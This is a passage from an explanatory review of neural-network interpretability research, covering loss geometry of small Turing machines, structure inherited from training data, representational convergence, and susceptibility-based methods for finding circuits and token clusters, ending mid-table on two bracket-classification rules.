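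H = [3c² + (a + d)² + (b + d + 2e + f)² + 4d²] / 6.

The four squares give four curved directions. They involve six coordinates, which leaves two more flat directions. Raising e and lowering b by twice as much leaves H unchanged to second order, as does raising f and lowering b by the same amount.

These trade-offs come from the input BA. To accept it, the machine has to move past the B and then switch to accept at the A, and an error at either step makes the same answer wrong. The flat directions therefore reflect two entries that the machine uses one after the other. However, b starts at zero and a probability can't be negative, so no noisy code lies along these directions. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge this but still take the directions as a sign of structure.

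The probability c, for the (A, accept) row, has a square to itself. When a string begins with A, the machine switches to accept in the first step and stays on the A, so it uses this row in the second step. A misreading then makes the correct answer wrong, and no steps remain to fix it. This is the only single error that affects these three inputs, and it affects no other inputs. The separate square therefore corresponds to a recognisable part of the program, the rule that maintains a decision once the machine has made it.

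Murfet and Troiani also cite the strong curvature in this direction as a sign of how critical the entry is, but this is less convincing because the curvature for c is only the third largest of four. On a scale where it is 3, the others are about 0.76, 3.73 and 8.52. The strongest direction is mostly a mixture of errors in the (B, reject) row, which keeps the machine searching.

Some of the 24 flat coordinates still matter. On input A, the universal machine might misread the symbol to write as B, and then misread the next state in the (B, accept) row as reject. Either error alone is harmless, but together they can produce a wrong answer. The probability of this is proportional to the product of two small numbers, so it contributes to H only at fourth order. The local learning coefficient captures such effects, but the Hessian does not.

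Murfet and Troiani prove that if only d types of error can occur, and the machine gives the right answers despite any C of them, then its coefficient is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 flat coordinates, with C = 1, the bound is 6, while a regular model with 24 parameters would have a coefficient of 12. A program can therefore count as simpler because it tolerates errors, not only because it is short.

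Murfet had made this point earlier in a forum post, *Simple versus short* (2024). The post says that nobody knows whether the training of neural networks also favours programs that correct their own errors. It suggests one possible example, "backup" attention heads in transformers, which take over when researchers disable other heads. However, the rows that carry out error correction can also go wrong, and nothing can correct an error in the last state the machine writes.

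### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani hypothesise from such examples that the internal structure of a Turing machine, and perhaps of a neural network, is encoded in the geometry of its loss and can be discovered from data. They call this hypothesis structural Bayesianism. Because the posterior depends on that geometry, Bayesian inference can favour programs that, in their words, "not only predict well but predict properly".

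The string detector supports the claim about encoding, since the program explains each flat and curved direction. But it is one tiny machine, and Murfet and Troiani already knew its table when they interpreted the geometry. Interpretability researchers have to infer the program from the geometry, and nobody could reconstruct the table's six rows from the four squares. The example also doesn't test the preference between programs, which would require comparing the posterior around two of them.

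Working backwards looks more feasible for some kinds of structure. Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two classes and then handles each class with its own rows. Errors in one set of rows can't affect inputs of the other class, so the Hessian has a block of zeros for pairs of rows from different sets.

Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, studied a similar kind of separation in 38,019 small machines. All of them accept a test string if it contains an A or a 0. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings pass through entirely different states after the start, while in others they share states.

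Snikkers and colleagues used susceptibilities, which here measure how the average loss around one entry of the program changes when one input becomes slightly more common. They arranged these in a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each program entry. If a machine keeps accepted and rejected strings apart, an error in a state reached only by rejected strings can't affect an accepted string. The researchers prove that, for such a machine, certain blocks of the matrix have rank at most 2, so every column in a block is a weighted sum of the same two columns.

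Their numerical estimates agreed with the theorem. The converse also held in this set of machines: whenever the blocks had such low rank, the machine kept the two kinds of string apart. So the researchers could detect this structure without looking at the program, but they had defined it beforehand and knew which pattern to look for.

### The machine that runs the code

All of this geometry depends on the universal machine as well as on the table. For example, the count of 2 for the probability e reflects two ways to fail that the string detector's table alone doesn't explain. They arise because the universal machine compares the current symbol with each row separately, so an error can affect one comparison without affecting the others. On input BA, the head should be on the A after the first step. If the comparison with the (A, reject) row goes wrong, no row matches and the state stays at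 reject. If the comparison with the (B, reject) row goes wrong, both rows match, and the later one replaces "accept" with "reject".

Consider a simpler universal machine that goes straight to the matching row and reads each entry once per simulated step. Counting the errors again gives

H = [3c² + (a + d)² + (b + e + f)² + 4d²] / 6.

After this change, the same 24 coordinates are flat and there are still four curved directions. But the curvatures change to about 0.76, 3, 3 and 5.24, and b and e now trade off equally instead of two to one.

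The choice can also determine whether two programs look different. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge had found a second string detector in their program search, which erases an A and moves left when it finds one. Murfet and Troiani compare the two detectors only in coordinate b, where the universal machine misreads "accept" as "reject" in the (A, reject) row. They find the same curvature for both.

The two detectors differ in curvature on the simpler universal machine. Suppose the error occurs in the first step on a string that begins with A. The first detector is still on the A, so it reads it again and accepts. The second has erased the A and moved to a blank, and it ends in reject. The error makes four of the six answers wrong for the second detector and one for the first, so the second detector's curvature is four times as large.

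Murfet and Troiani describe a more extreme case, a universal machine with an extra look-up table. When it recognises a certain part of a program, it skips that part and returns the answer directly. Any structure inside the skipped part then disappears from the geometry.

Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Turing machine has no single correct geometry, and that it is probably unreasonable to expect one. They attribute internal structure to "the dynamical system that represents their execution", meaning the universal machine at work on the table's rows, rather than to the table alone. Description length similarly depends on the choice of language, but a theorem limits the difference to a constant. They know of no such theorem for the geometry, and say it is unclear what its statement could be.

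Two universal machines can differ in important ways even if both simulate every step. Some of the machines that Snikkers and colleagues studied treat A and B exactly as they treat 0 and 1. The researchers prove that this symmetry appears in the susceptibilities, but the proof requires a universal machine for which the order of the rows doesn't matter. Murfet and Troiani's machine doesn't meet this condition, so Snikkers and colleagues built another.

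This is a serious difficulty for the geometric notion. With no limits on the universal machine, someone could hide almost any structure, much as unrestricted alignment maps can make a network match almost any algorithm. An obvious remedy is to allow only universal machines that carry out every step of the program. The steps are clear for a Turing machine, because each use of a row is one step, but deciding what the steps are in a neural network is part of the problem.

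### What runs the code in a neural network

One commenter on *Simple versus short* recalls asking people which universal machine they had in mind when they said that networks prefer simple programs. They replied either that the choice changes the answer only by a constant, or that the preference is really about volume in the space of weights.

Murfet and Troiani compare changes to a network's weights with errors in reading a table, but they don't work out what would play the role of the universal machine. By analogy, the weights correspond to the table and the architecture to the universal machine. The architecture fixes how the weights and activations are multiplied and added, and where functions such as ReLU apply. This correspondence is an inference from their argument, not a result they prove.

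If the inference is right, networks have one advantage over Turing machines. A Turing machine's table can run on many universal machines, so someone has to choose one, but a trained network comes with its own architecture. A look-up table that skips layers would be a different network.

The choice also arises when researchers decide which changes to the weights to consider. When Kumar and colleagues rewrote their skull network as ordinary layers, they kept its function the same but could have changed its geometry, because the new version has different weights to vary. A researcher who wants to explain training may also have to count gradient descent as part of the system that runs the code, since training can affect two settings of the weights differently even if they compute the same function.

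*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) measures how much depends on the permitted changes by starting from a network's predictions and counting the independent ways a given family of changes can alter them. For addition modulo p, with a probability for every possible answer, the count is p²(p − 1) if the answers to each pair of numbers can change separately, as in a stored table, and p − 1 if every pair has to follow one shared rule. For p = 113, the counts are 1,430,128 and 112, although the starting predictions are identical.

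Lžičař then trained small networks on this task. In the same trained network, for p = 5, the count was 100 when all the weights could vary and 4 when only the shared changes were allowed. Networks with random weights gave the same two counts. The counts therefore depend on which changes the researcher permits, and don't show that training produced a shared rule.

Choosing the right family of changes requires other evidence. Lžičař looked for such evidence in small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct internal variables were known in advance. Lžičař tested whether small changes along a pair of directions could account for the effect of removing the compiler's own pair. On sequences held out from the fitting, the compiler's pair accounted for the effect almost perfectly, while the wrong variables left a relative error of at least 0.67. At the final output,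 however, 500 random pairs of directions all did as well as the correct pair. Networks that were not compiled have no correct pair to compare with.

The geometry depends on the inputs even when the architecture and the permitted changes are fixed. If all the test strings had begun with B, the string detector would never have used its (A, accept) row in two steps, and c would have been as flat as the other 24 coordinates.

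## Structure inherited from the training data

Some researchers think that the training data shape a network's internal structure as well as the geometry of the loss. They hold that the internal structure mirrors structure in the data, so we should define structure in the data first and derive the network's structure from it.

### Animals and plants come first

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues trace this view to a 2004 book on concept learning by the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland. Rogers and McClelland argued that structure inside brains and artificial networks mirrors structure in what they learn from, and that both kinds of structure are related to the stages of learning. In one of their simulations, a network learned the properties of animals and plants. Its hidden activations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally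 the individual items.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived this order for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two tables of weights in turn, with no ReLU between them. A single table could compute the same functions but would learn them differently.

A slightly enlarged version of their example has four items and seven properties:

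| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition decomposes such a table into a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of items with a pattern of properties, and its singular value measures its strength. Here the strongest mode represents what the four items have in common and has strength √7 ≈ 2.65. The mode that separates animals from plants has strength √3 ≈ 1.73. The modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have strength 1.

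If training starts from small weights and takes small steps, and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode separately. A mode of strength s that starts at a small value ε takes the time

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the step size and the number of examples. Apart from the logarithm, the time is proportional to 1/s. With ε = 0.001, the four modes take about 3.0, 4.3, 6.9 and 6.9 times τ, so broad distinctions come before fine ones. With a single table of weights, the factor 1/s disappears and all four modes take between 6.9 and 7.9 times τ.

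The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. The two strongest modes each add as much as 0.25 to the network's score for "salmon flies", because the canary flies and the salmon resembles it. The mode that separates canary from salmon eventually subtracts 0.5, but it develops later, so the score climbs to about 0.38 before returning to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones, an idea nobody taught them.

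The modes depend on the structure of the data. When the items form a ring in which neighbours share more properties, the modes are waves around the ring. This may be one reason language models represent the weekdays in a circle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models to word co-occurrence.

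Data can also contain structure that the network never learns. Suppose 1,000 items have 1,600 possible properties, and a category is a group of items that tend to share certain properties. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network can learn the category only if the number of its items times the number of its properties exceeds √(1,000 × 1,600) ≈ 1,265. It can learn a category of 40 items and 40 properties, but not one of 30 items and 30 properties.

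### Modes of text

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, apply the same decomposition to language. In an equivalent form of their definition, a matrix has a column for every context x and a row for every continuation y, with the entries

q(y|x) · √q(x).

Here q(y|x) is the probability that y follows the context x, and q(x) is the probability of that context. The modes of the text are the components of this matrix's singular value decomposition.

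Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, illustrate modes with sentences that end in a full stop and continue with either a capitalised word or a new line. Suppose there are two such contexts, each with probability 1/2. After the first, the probabilities of a capitalised word and a new line are 0.9 and 0.1. After the second, they are 0.1 and 0.9. Since √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, the matrix is

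| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 0.71 × 0.9 | 0.71 × 0.1 |
| New line | 0.71 × 0.1 | 0.71 × 0.9 |

The relation between contexts and continuations has two modes. The uniform mode treats the contexts alike and gives both continuations a probability of 0.5. The contrast mode adds 0.4 to the continuation that a context favours and subtracts 0.4 from the other, giving 0.9 and 0.1. The modes have strengths of 0.71 and 0.57, a ratio of 1 to 0.8. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the ratio would be 1 to 0.2, and a language model that learned like a deep linear network would take roughly five times as long to learn the contrast mode as the uniform mode. Transformers are not linear, so this is only an analogy.

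Chen and Murfet also looked for modes in the Pile, a large public collection of text. One mode pairs contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with the continuation "to". Another pairs words like "Additionally" and "Similarly" with a comma. They found these recognisable patterns without looking inside a network.

Chen and Murfet also connect modes to the geometry of the loss. They prove that if a network's gradients barely respond to the weaker modes, the usual sampler follows nearly the same path as it would on simplified data without those modes. Estimates of the local learning coefficient would then describe the geometry for the simplified data, not the real data. They argue that the assumption about gradients is plausible but do not measure whether it holds.

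### Beliefs about a hidden process

In another account, the structure in the data is a hidden process that generates the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) considers processes that move between hidden states by chance and emit a token with each move. To predict the next token well, an observer has to work out which state the process is in. The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule after every token.

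One of their processes repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first two tokens are 0 and 1, the random bit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is always 0 in the first case and is 1 three times out of four in the second. Two belief states can therefore give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

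When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For one such process, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states. The map's output showed the same fractal. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

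A harder case is a process that repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The researchers could not recover the belief states from any single layer, but they could from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered states matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information about tokens beyond the next one, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

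These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The experiments show only that the belief states can be read from the activations, not that the network updates them by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, contain the same geometry. This supports the view that the geometry comes more from the data than from the transformer architecture.

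*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) examines how these representations change with more training. The study trained transformers on the fractal process, varying the number of training steps but keeping the model size fixed at about 142,000 weights. In 16 runs of 10 million steps, the error in the belief states and the excess prediction loss both fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps, and the fractal became steadily sharper.

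In one run that continued for 100 million steps, the error in the belief states eventually rose again, then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was heading for a representation close to the Bayesian ideal but not identical to it, since a transformer of limited size can't compute the ideal exactly. The network could then be closer to the ideal partway through training than at the end. A simple model of this idea reproduces the dip and the plateau but does not match the measured values. The study also shows only a correlation, so the sharper representations may not have caused the better predictions.

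### From data to structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues combine such results into a chain. Patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss, the geometry shapes how the network develops during training, and this development produces the internal structure that determines how the network generalises.

The loss is an average over the data, so the first link holds by definition. It is harder to identify which pattern in the data produces which feature of the geometry. Researchers can do this exactly for small cases, such as the Turing machine that detects an A, but not for a language model.

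There is good evidence that patterns in the data affect the order of learning. Saxe and colleagues derived this mathematically for deep linear networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models first learned which tokens follow which, then longer sequences, and later induction and the matching of nested brackets.

The evidence that geometry controls this development is weaker. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a solution that generalised and had a lower estimated learning coefficient, then moved to one that memorised and had a higher coefficient. Internal model selection predicts this order for Bayesian learning as data accumulate. The study shows that training resembles Bayesian learning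 in this respect, but not that the two have a common cause.

The rest of the chain is mostly conjecture. A network may pass through stages that leave little trace in its final weights, and differences in structure may not account for all differences in generalisation. A stronger conjecture is that researchers could work backwards from a structure they want to data that would produce it.

### Same data, different structure

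Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that structure in the data "determines" internal structure. Taken literally, this is too strong, as the two skull networks and their own discussion of underspecification show.

The deep linear network shows exactly how much the data leave open. Let V be the table of item patterns, U the table of property patterns and A the table of mode strengths. The trained weights are then

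W¹ = Q√A Vᵀ, W² = U√A Q⁻¹,

where Q can be any invertible matrix. It cancels when the two tables are multiplied, so it has no effect on the outputs. But it does affect which items have similar activations.

In the four-item example, if Q changes nothing, the canary's activations are a distance of 1.41 from the salmon's and 1.65 from the oak's. If Q instead doubles the hidden coordinate that separates canary from salmon, and W² halves the weights applied to it, every prediction stays the same, but the canary is now 2.83 from the salmon and only 2.06 from the oak. Anyone who took similarity between activations to be the network's structure would conclude that this network groups canaries with oaks.

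Saxe and colleagues found this freedom in trained networks too. Networks that started from different small random weights had different individual neurons but nearly the same similarities between items. Networks that started from large random weights learned the same input-output map but had different similarities. Saxe and colleagues also proved that the similarities must agree if the networks solve the task with the smallest possible weights.

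It is reasonable to claim that the data determine the structure once we fix the architecture, the starting weights and the training method, but then those choices are part of the explanation. The data alone do not even determine the order of learning, since a linear network with a single weight matrix learns the same modes almost simultaneously.

The recipe can also add structure that the data do not have. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of 432 possible tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10 and loses no information, because the processes are independent. In a trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, even though the network had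 room for more. Nothing in the tokens marked the five parts, so the network had learned them from statistics alone.

This result supports the idea that networks mirror their data. In a follow-up experiment, the team replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within hundreds of steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. The early structure was simpler than that of the data, so it must have come partly from the way the networks learn. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent tendency, so the transformer architecture can't be the whole reason.

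### Do different networks converge?

If structure comes mainly from the data, networks that learn from similar data should resemble one another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world as the networks improve. They reported convergence even between image and text networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

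How similar two networks' representations appear depends heavily on the measure used. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common measures inflate the similarity scores of large networks. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 for representations that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Unrelated representations should score 0, but their score rises with the number of dimensions. For pure noise spread evenly over d dimensions and measured on n inputs, the score is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two such representations score about 0.09 if they have 100 dimensions and 0.5 if they have 1,000.

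Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score by luck, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs the activations belonged to and counting only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall shape. It remained for a measure of whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, chance agreement on this measure is about 1%, however wide the networks are. The distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are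 near each other.

That correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to a maximum over layers can remove a trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in how local they are. The contrast may therefore be between relations and distances rather than local and global shape.

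Similarity between networks may also come from shared architecture rather than training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture and finds that training makes the models less alike. Chance could raise the two scores by different amounts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a high score between trained networks does not prove that they learned the same thing.

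*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that aligned representations may reflect spurious correlations and not a shared reality. It also offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The data-structure view requires only this modest reading. However, similarity between networks' representations does not establish what computation the networks perform, and neither does a list of features.

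### What counts as structure in the data

The data-structure view needs a definition of "structure in the data"; otherwise it replaces one undefined notion with another. Modes provide a definition, but they depend on several choices, including whether to weight contexts by frequency. In the example with full stops, suppose the first context becomes nine times as common as the second while the probabilities after each stay the same. The weaker mode then falls from 0.8 to about 0.32 times the strength of the stronger one, and the stronger mode mostly reflects what follows the common context. Weighting by frequency may be right for explaining training, since a network sees common contexts more often. But Chen and Murfet's examples from the Pile leave it out, so they do not quite follow the definition.

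The modes also depend on the length of the context. In the process with two random bits and their XOR, one token does not help predict the next, so contexts of one token give only a uniform mode. With contexts of two tokens, the next token is the XOR of those two with probability 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3, and a contrast mode appears with a third of the uniform mode's strength. How the tokeniser splits the text also affects the modes, as Chen and Murfet acknowledge.

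Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same stream of tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues choose the smallest, which has a standard mathematical form. They also note that any set of token sequences can be described by some hidden process, if that process may have infinitely many states. No observation could therefore show that a data source lacks a hidden process. The claim that trained networks represent belief states linearly, however, could be false. A transformer built by hand predicts the XOR process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

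For natural language, nobody can make the comparison directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect the belief states to need more dimensions than a transformer has, so a network could hold them only in compressed form, and it is unclear which information would remain. Finding all the modes would require the true probability of every continuation in every context, which nobody knows. Gordon and colleagues therefore start from the network and try to infer the modes from its responses to small changes in the data.

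## Reading structure from responses to changes in the data

Physicists learn about the inside of a material by disturbing it, for example with light or a magnetic field, and working out what kind of structure would respond the way it does. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on this practice to define internal structure as whatever causes the pattern in a system's responses to outside disturbances. For a neural network, the disturbance is a small change in the training data, such as slightly more computer code, and the response is a change in some measurable property of the network. Researchers can measure these responses without knowing the modes of the data.

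### Susceptibility as a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ the distribution of some other text. Mixing in a proportion h of the other text gives

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′.

Changing the data changes the loss L(w), and so changes the posterior distribution over the weights w. Choose any quantity φ(w) that depends on the weights, which physicists call an observable, and write ⟨φ⟩_h for its average over the posterior when the data come from q_h. The susceptibility is

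χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩_h with h, at h = 0),

where n is the number of examples and the product nβ sets how strongly the posterior favours low loss.

This definition seems to require two posteriors, one for each set of data, but one is enough. Let ΔL(w) be the loss of w on the other text minus its loss on the training distribution. The loss on the mixture is then L + hΔL, so the change in the data multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), apart from rescaling. For small h this factor is about 1 − nβhΔL(w), which gives

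⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Therefore

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

Weight settings that do relatively well on the new text gain probability, so the average of φ rises if φ tends to be high for those settings and falls if it tends to be low.

Suppose the posterior contains only two settings, each with probability 1/2. One has φ = 1 and ΔL = −0.1, and the other has φ = 3 and ΔL = 0.1. The average of φ is 2, the covariance is 0.1 and χ is −0.1. With nβ = 30 and h = 0.01, the formula predicts that the average will fall by 30 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.03, to 1.97. Recalculating the posterior also gives 1.97.

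### Sampling near a trained network

Nobody can calculate the posterior of a real network, so researchers sample from it near the trained weights. They use the same sampler as for the local learning coefficient, including its pull towards the trained weights. For each sample, they record φ and the loss on the other text, then calculate the covariance between the two. The same samples can be used for many texts, because each new text only adds another loss to record.

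To study a single attention head, Baker and colleagues set φ to the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. The average of this rise also determines the estimate of the head's local learning coefficient, so the susceptibility indicates roughly how that coefficient would change with the data.

Each head needs its own sampling run, which is the main cost. Measuring all 384 heads at one point in training cost about $2,000 for the Pythia model with 410 million weights and about $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion.

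The added text can be as small as one token in one context. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens and interpret the sign of the result. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely, so the head seems to help predict it. They say that such a head "expresses" the pattern. A positive value means that those changes tend to make the token more likely, and they say that the head "suppresses" the pattern.

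### A matrix of responses

The susceptibilities form a matrix with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. An invented example has two heads and four kinds of token:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 2 | 4 |
| Word ending | 4 | 2 |
| Word start | −3 | −3 |
| Space | −3 | −3 |

This matrix is the sum of two simpler ones. In the first, both heads have 3 for repeated phrases and word endings, and −3 for word starts and spaces. In the second, head A has −1 for repeated phrases and 1 for word endings, head B has the opposite values, and the other rows are zero. Principal component analysis finds such patterns and orders them by how much of the variation they explain, here about 95% and 5%.

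Each component pairs a pattern in the data with a pattern across the network's parts. The second component pairs the difference between repeated phrases and word endings with the difference between the two heads. It suggests that head A contributes more than head B to predicting repeated phrases, although both values in that row are positive.

### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no ordinary layers of neurons. Earlier research had found an induction circuit in this network, a group of heads that together continue repeated phrases.

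Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head records in the activations at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came just before. In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Ada" uses this information to attend to "Lovelace" and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. In this network, the circuit has two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token.

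The components explained these shares of the variation:

| | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
| Second layer | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |

The first component is nearly uniform across heads. It mainly separates word-ending tokens from spaces and word-starting tokens. Baker and colleagues connect it with learning where words begin and end.

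The second component contrasts word endings with repeated phrases. All five heads of the induction circuit fall on one side of it, and the other 11 heads fall on the other. Each layer has eight heads, which can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so an exact match in both layers is very unlikely to be luck. The same division appeared in all four networks trained from different random starts. The researchers already knew the circuit, but they did not use that knowledge in the calculation.

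The third component is less clear. It involves closing brackets, and three of the five heads on its positive side were already known to help match brackets. One of the other two seems to specialise partly in pairs such as a verb and its particle.

Baker and colleagues also compared each head's susceptibilities with the effect of removing the head, and found very little correlation for individual tokens. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. But it also means that removing a head does not confirm what we might infer from its susceptibilities about individual tokens.

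### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues extended the method to Pythia-14M, a small language model, using 780,000 tokens, each with its context, from 13 kinds of text. They gave each token a list of susceptibilities, one for each attention head. In their theory, a token's response is a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes of the data, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar lists.

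For each token, they subtracted the average across heads, which removes the dominant uniform component. They then linked every token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, the proportion of a group's connections that lead outside it. Filan and colleagues used the same ratio for groups of neurons.

The search found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of one symbol, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics, or an opening bracket in "f(x)" and one in a list of options marked (a), (b) and (c). Others group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

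Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M, because none were available for the 14M model. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this number, since each token belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features. The overlap is still useful evidence, because one method uses activations and the other uses how losses vary with the weights.

 

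The researchers also tested the clusters in larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. If a cluster reflects a genuine pattern, its tokens should stay close together when the susceptibilities come from a different model. In every larger model, the clusters had conductance well below 1, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. Random sets are a weak comparison because many clusters consist of a single repeated token, and two models could group its occurrences together for that reason alone. Searching for new clusters in the larger models also found fewer, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, or that responses to more patterns blur the clusters.

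### Comparing inputs with each other

The observable can also be the loss on an individual example, which doesn't belong to any particular part of the network. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) distinguish influence matrices, which use these losses as observables, from matrices that pair data with components.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the second approach to measure whether a network treats two inputs alike. For inputs z and z′, the loss kernel is

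K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)],

where ℓ is the loss on one input and the covariance is over sampled weights near the trained network. A high value means that the same changes to the weights tend to harm both inputs. If two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, and the total loss is the sum of their losses, the covariance between them should be zero.

Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. Covariances between an addition and a division were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. The inputs formed two main groups, plus a small one for divisions of 0, whose answer is always 0. This agrees with the prediction, but zero covariance does not prove that the tasks use separate weights. For example, if the distribution of w is symmetric around zero, w and w² have zero covariance although both depend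 on w.

They also applied the kernel to 10,000 photographs and an image classifier. The resulting groups resembled a standard hierarchy of concepts, with animals separated from objects and dogs from birds. The untrained classifier showed no coherent groups, and during training the broad groups appeared before the fine ones. The kernel can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one, which the usual score for autoencoder features cannot do.

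### Choosing data to change the structure

If the matrix χ predicts how a small change in the data affects the observables, researchers can also use it in reverse. Write dh for the list of changes to the data and dμ for the resulting changes in the observables. Leaving out the factor nβ,

dμ = χ dh.

Wang and Murfet choose the change in the observables they want, dμ, and calculate the smallest change in the data weighting, dh, that should produce it. They call this patterning. Some changes in the observables are impossible because no reweighting of the available data would produce them.

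They first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight transformer. The second component pairs the circuit with a pattern of tokens, mostly in repeated phrases, so they changed how much those tokens counted during training. They trained four networks at each of four weightings:

- At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form.
- At normal weight, a network typically had one induction head and sometimes two.
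- At double weight, the circuit formed earlier.
- At four times the weight, it also formed earlier, and networks often had three induction heads.

The result at zero weight is unsurprising, since training does little to teach a network to continue repeated phrases if mistakes on them don't add to the loss. Someone who knew about the circuit could have picked similar tokens without calculating any susceptibilities. But the experiment does show that the component identifies data the circuit depends on.

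### Two rules for classifying brackets

A harder test, using the bracket-classifying networks, is to choose between two rules that fit the training data equally well. The Nested rule goes through a string from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It accepts the string if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. The Equal-Count rule checks only that the total ends at zero.

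| String | Nested | Equal-Count | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | yes |
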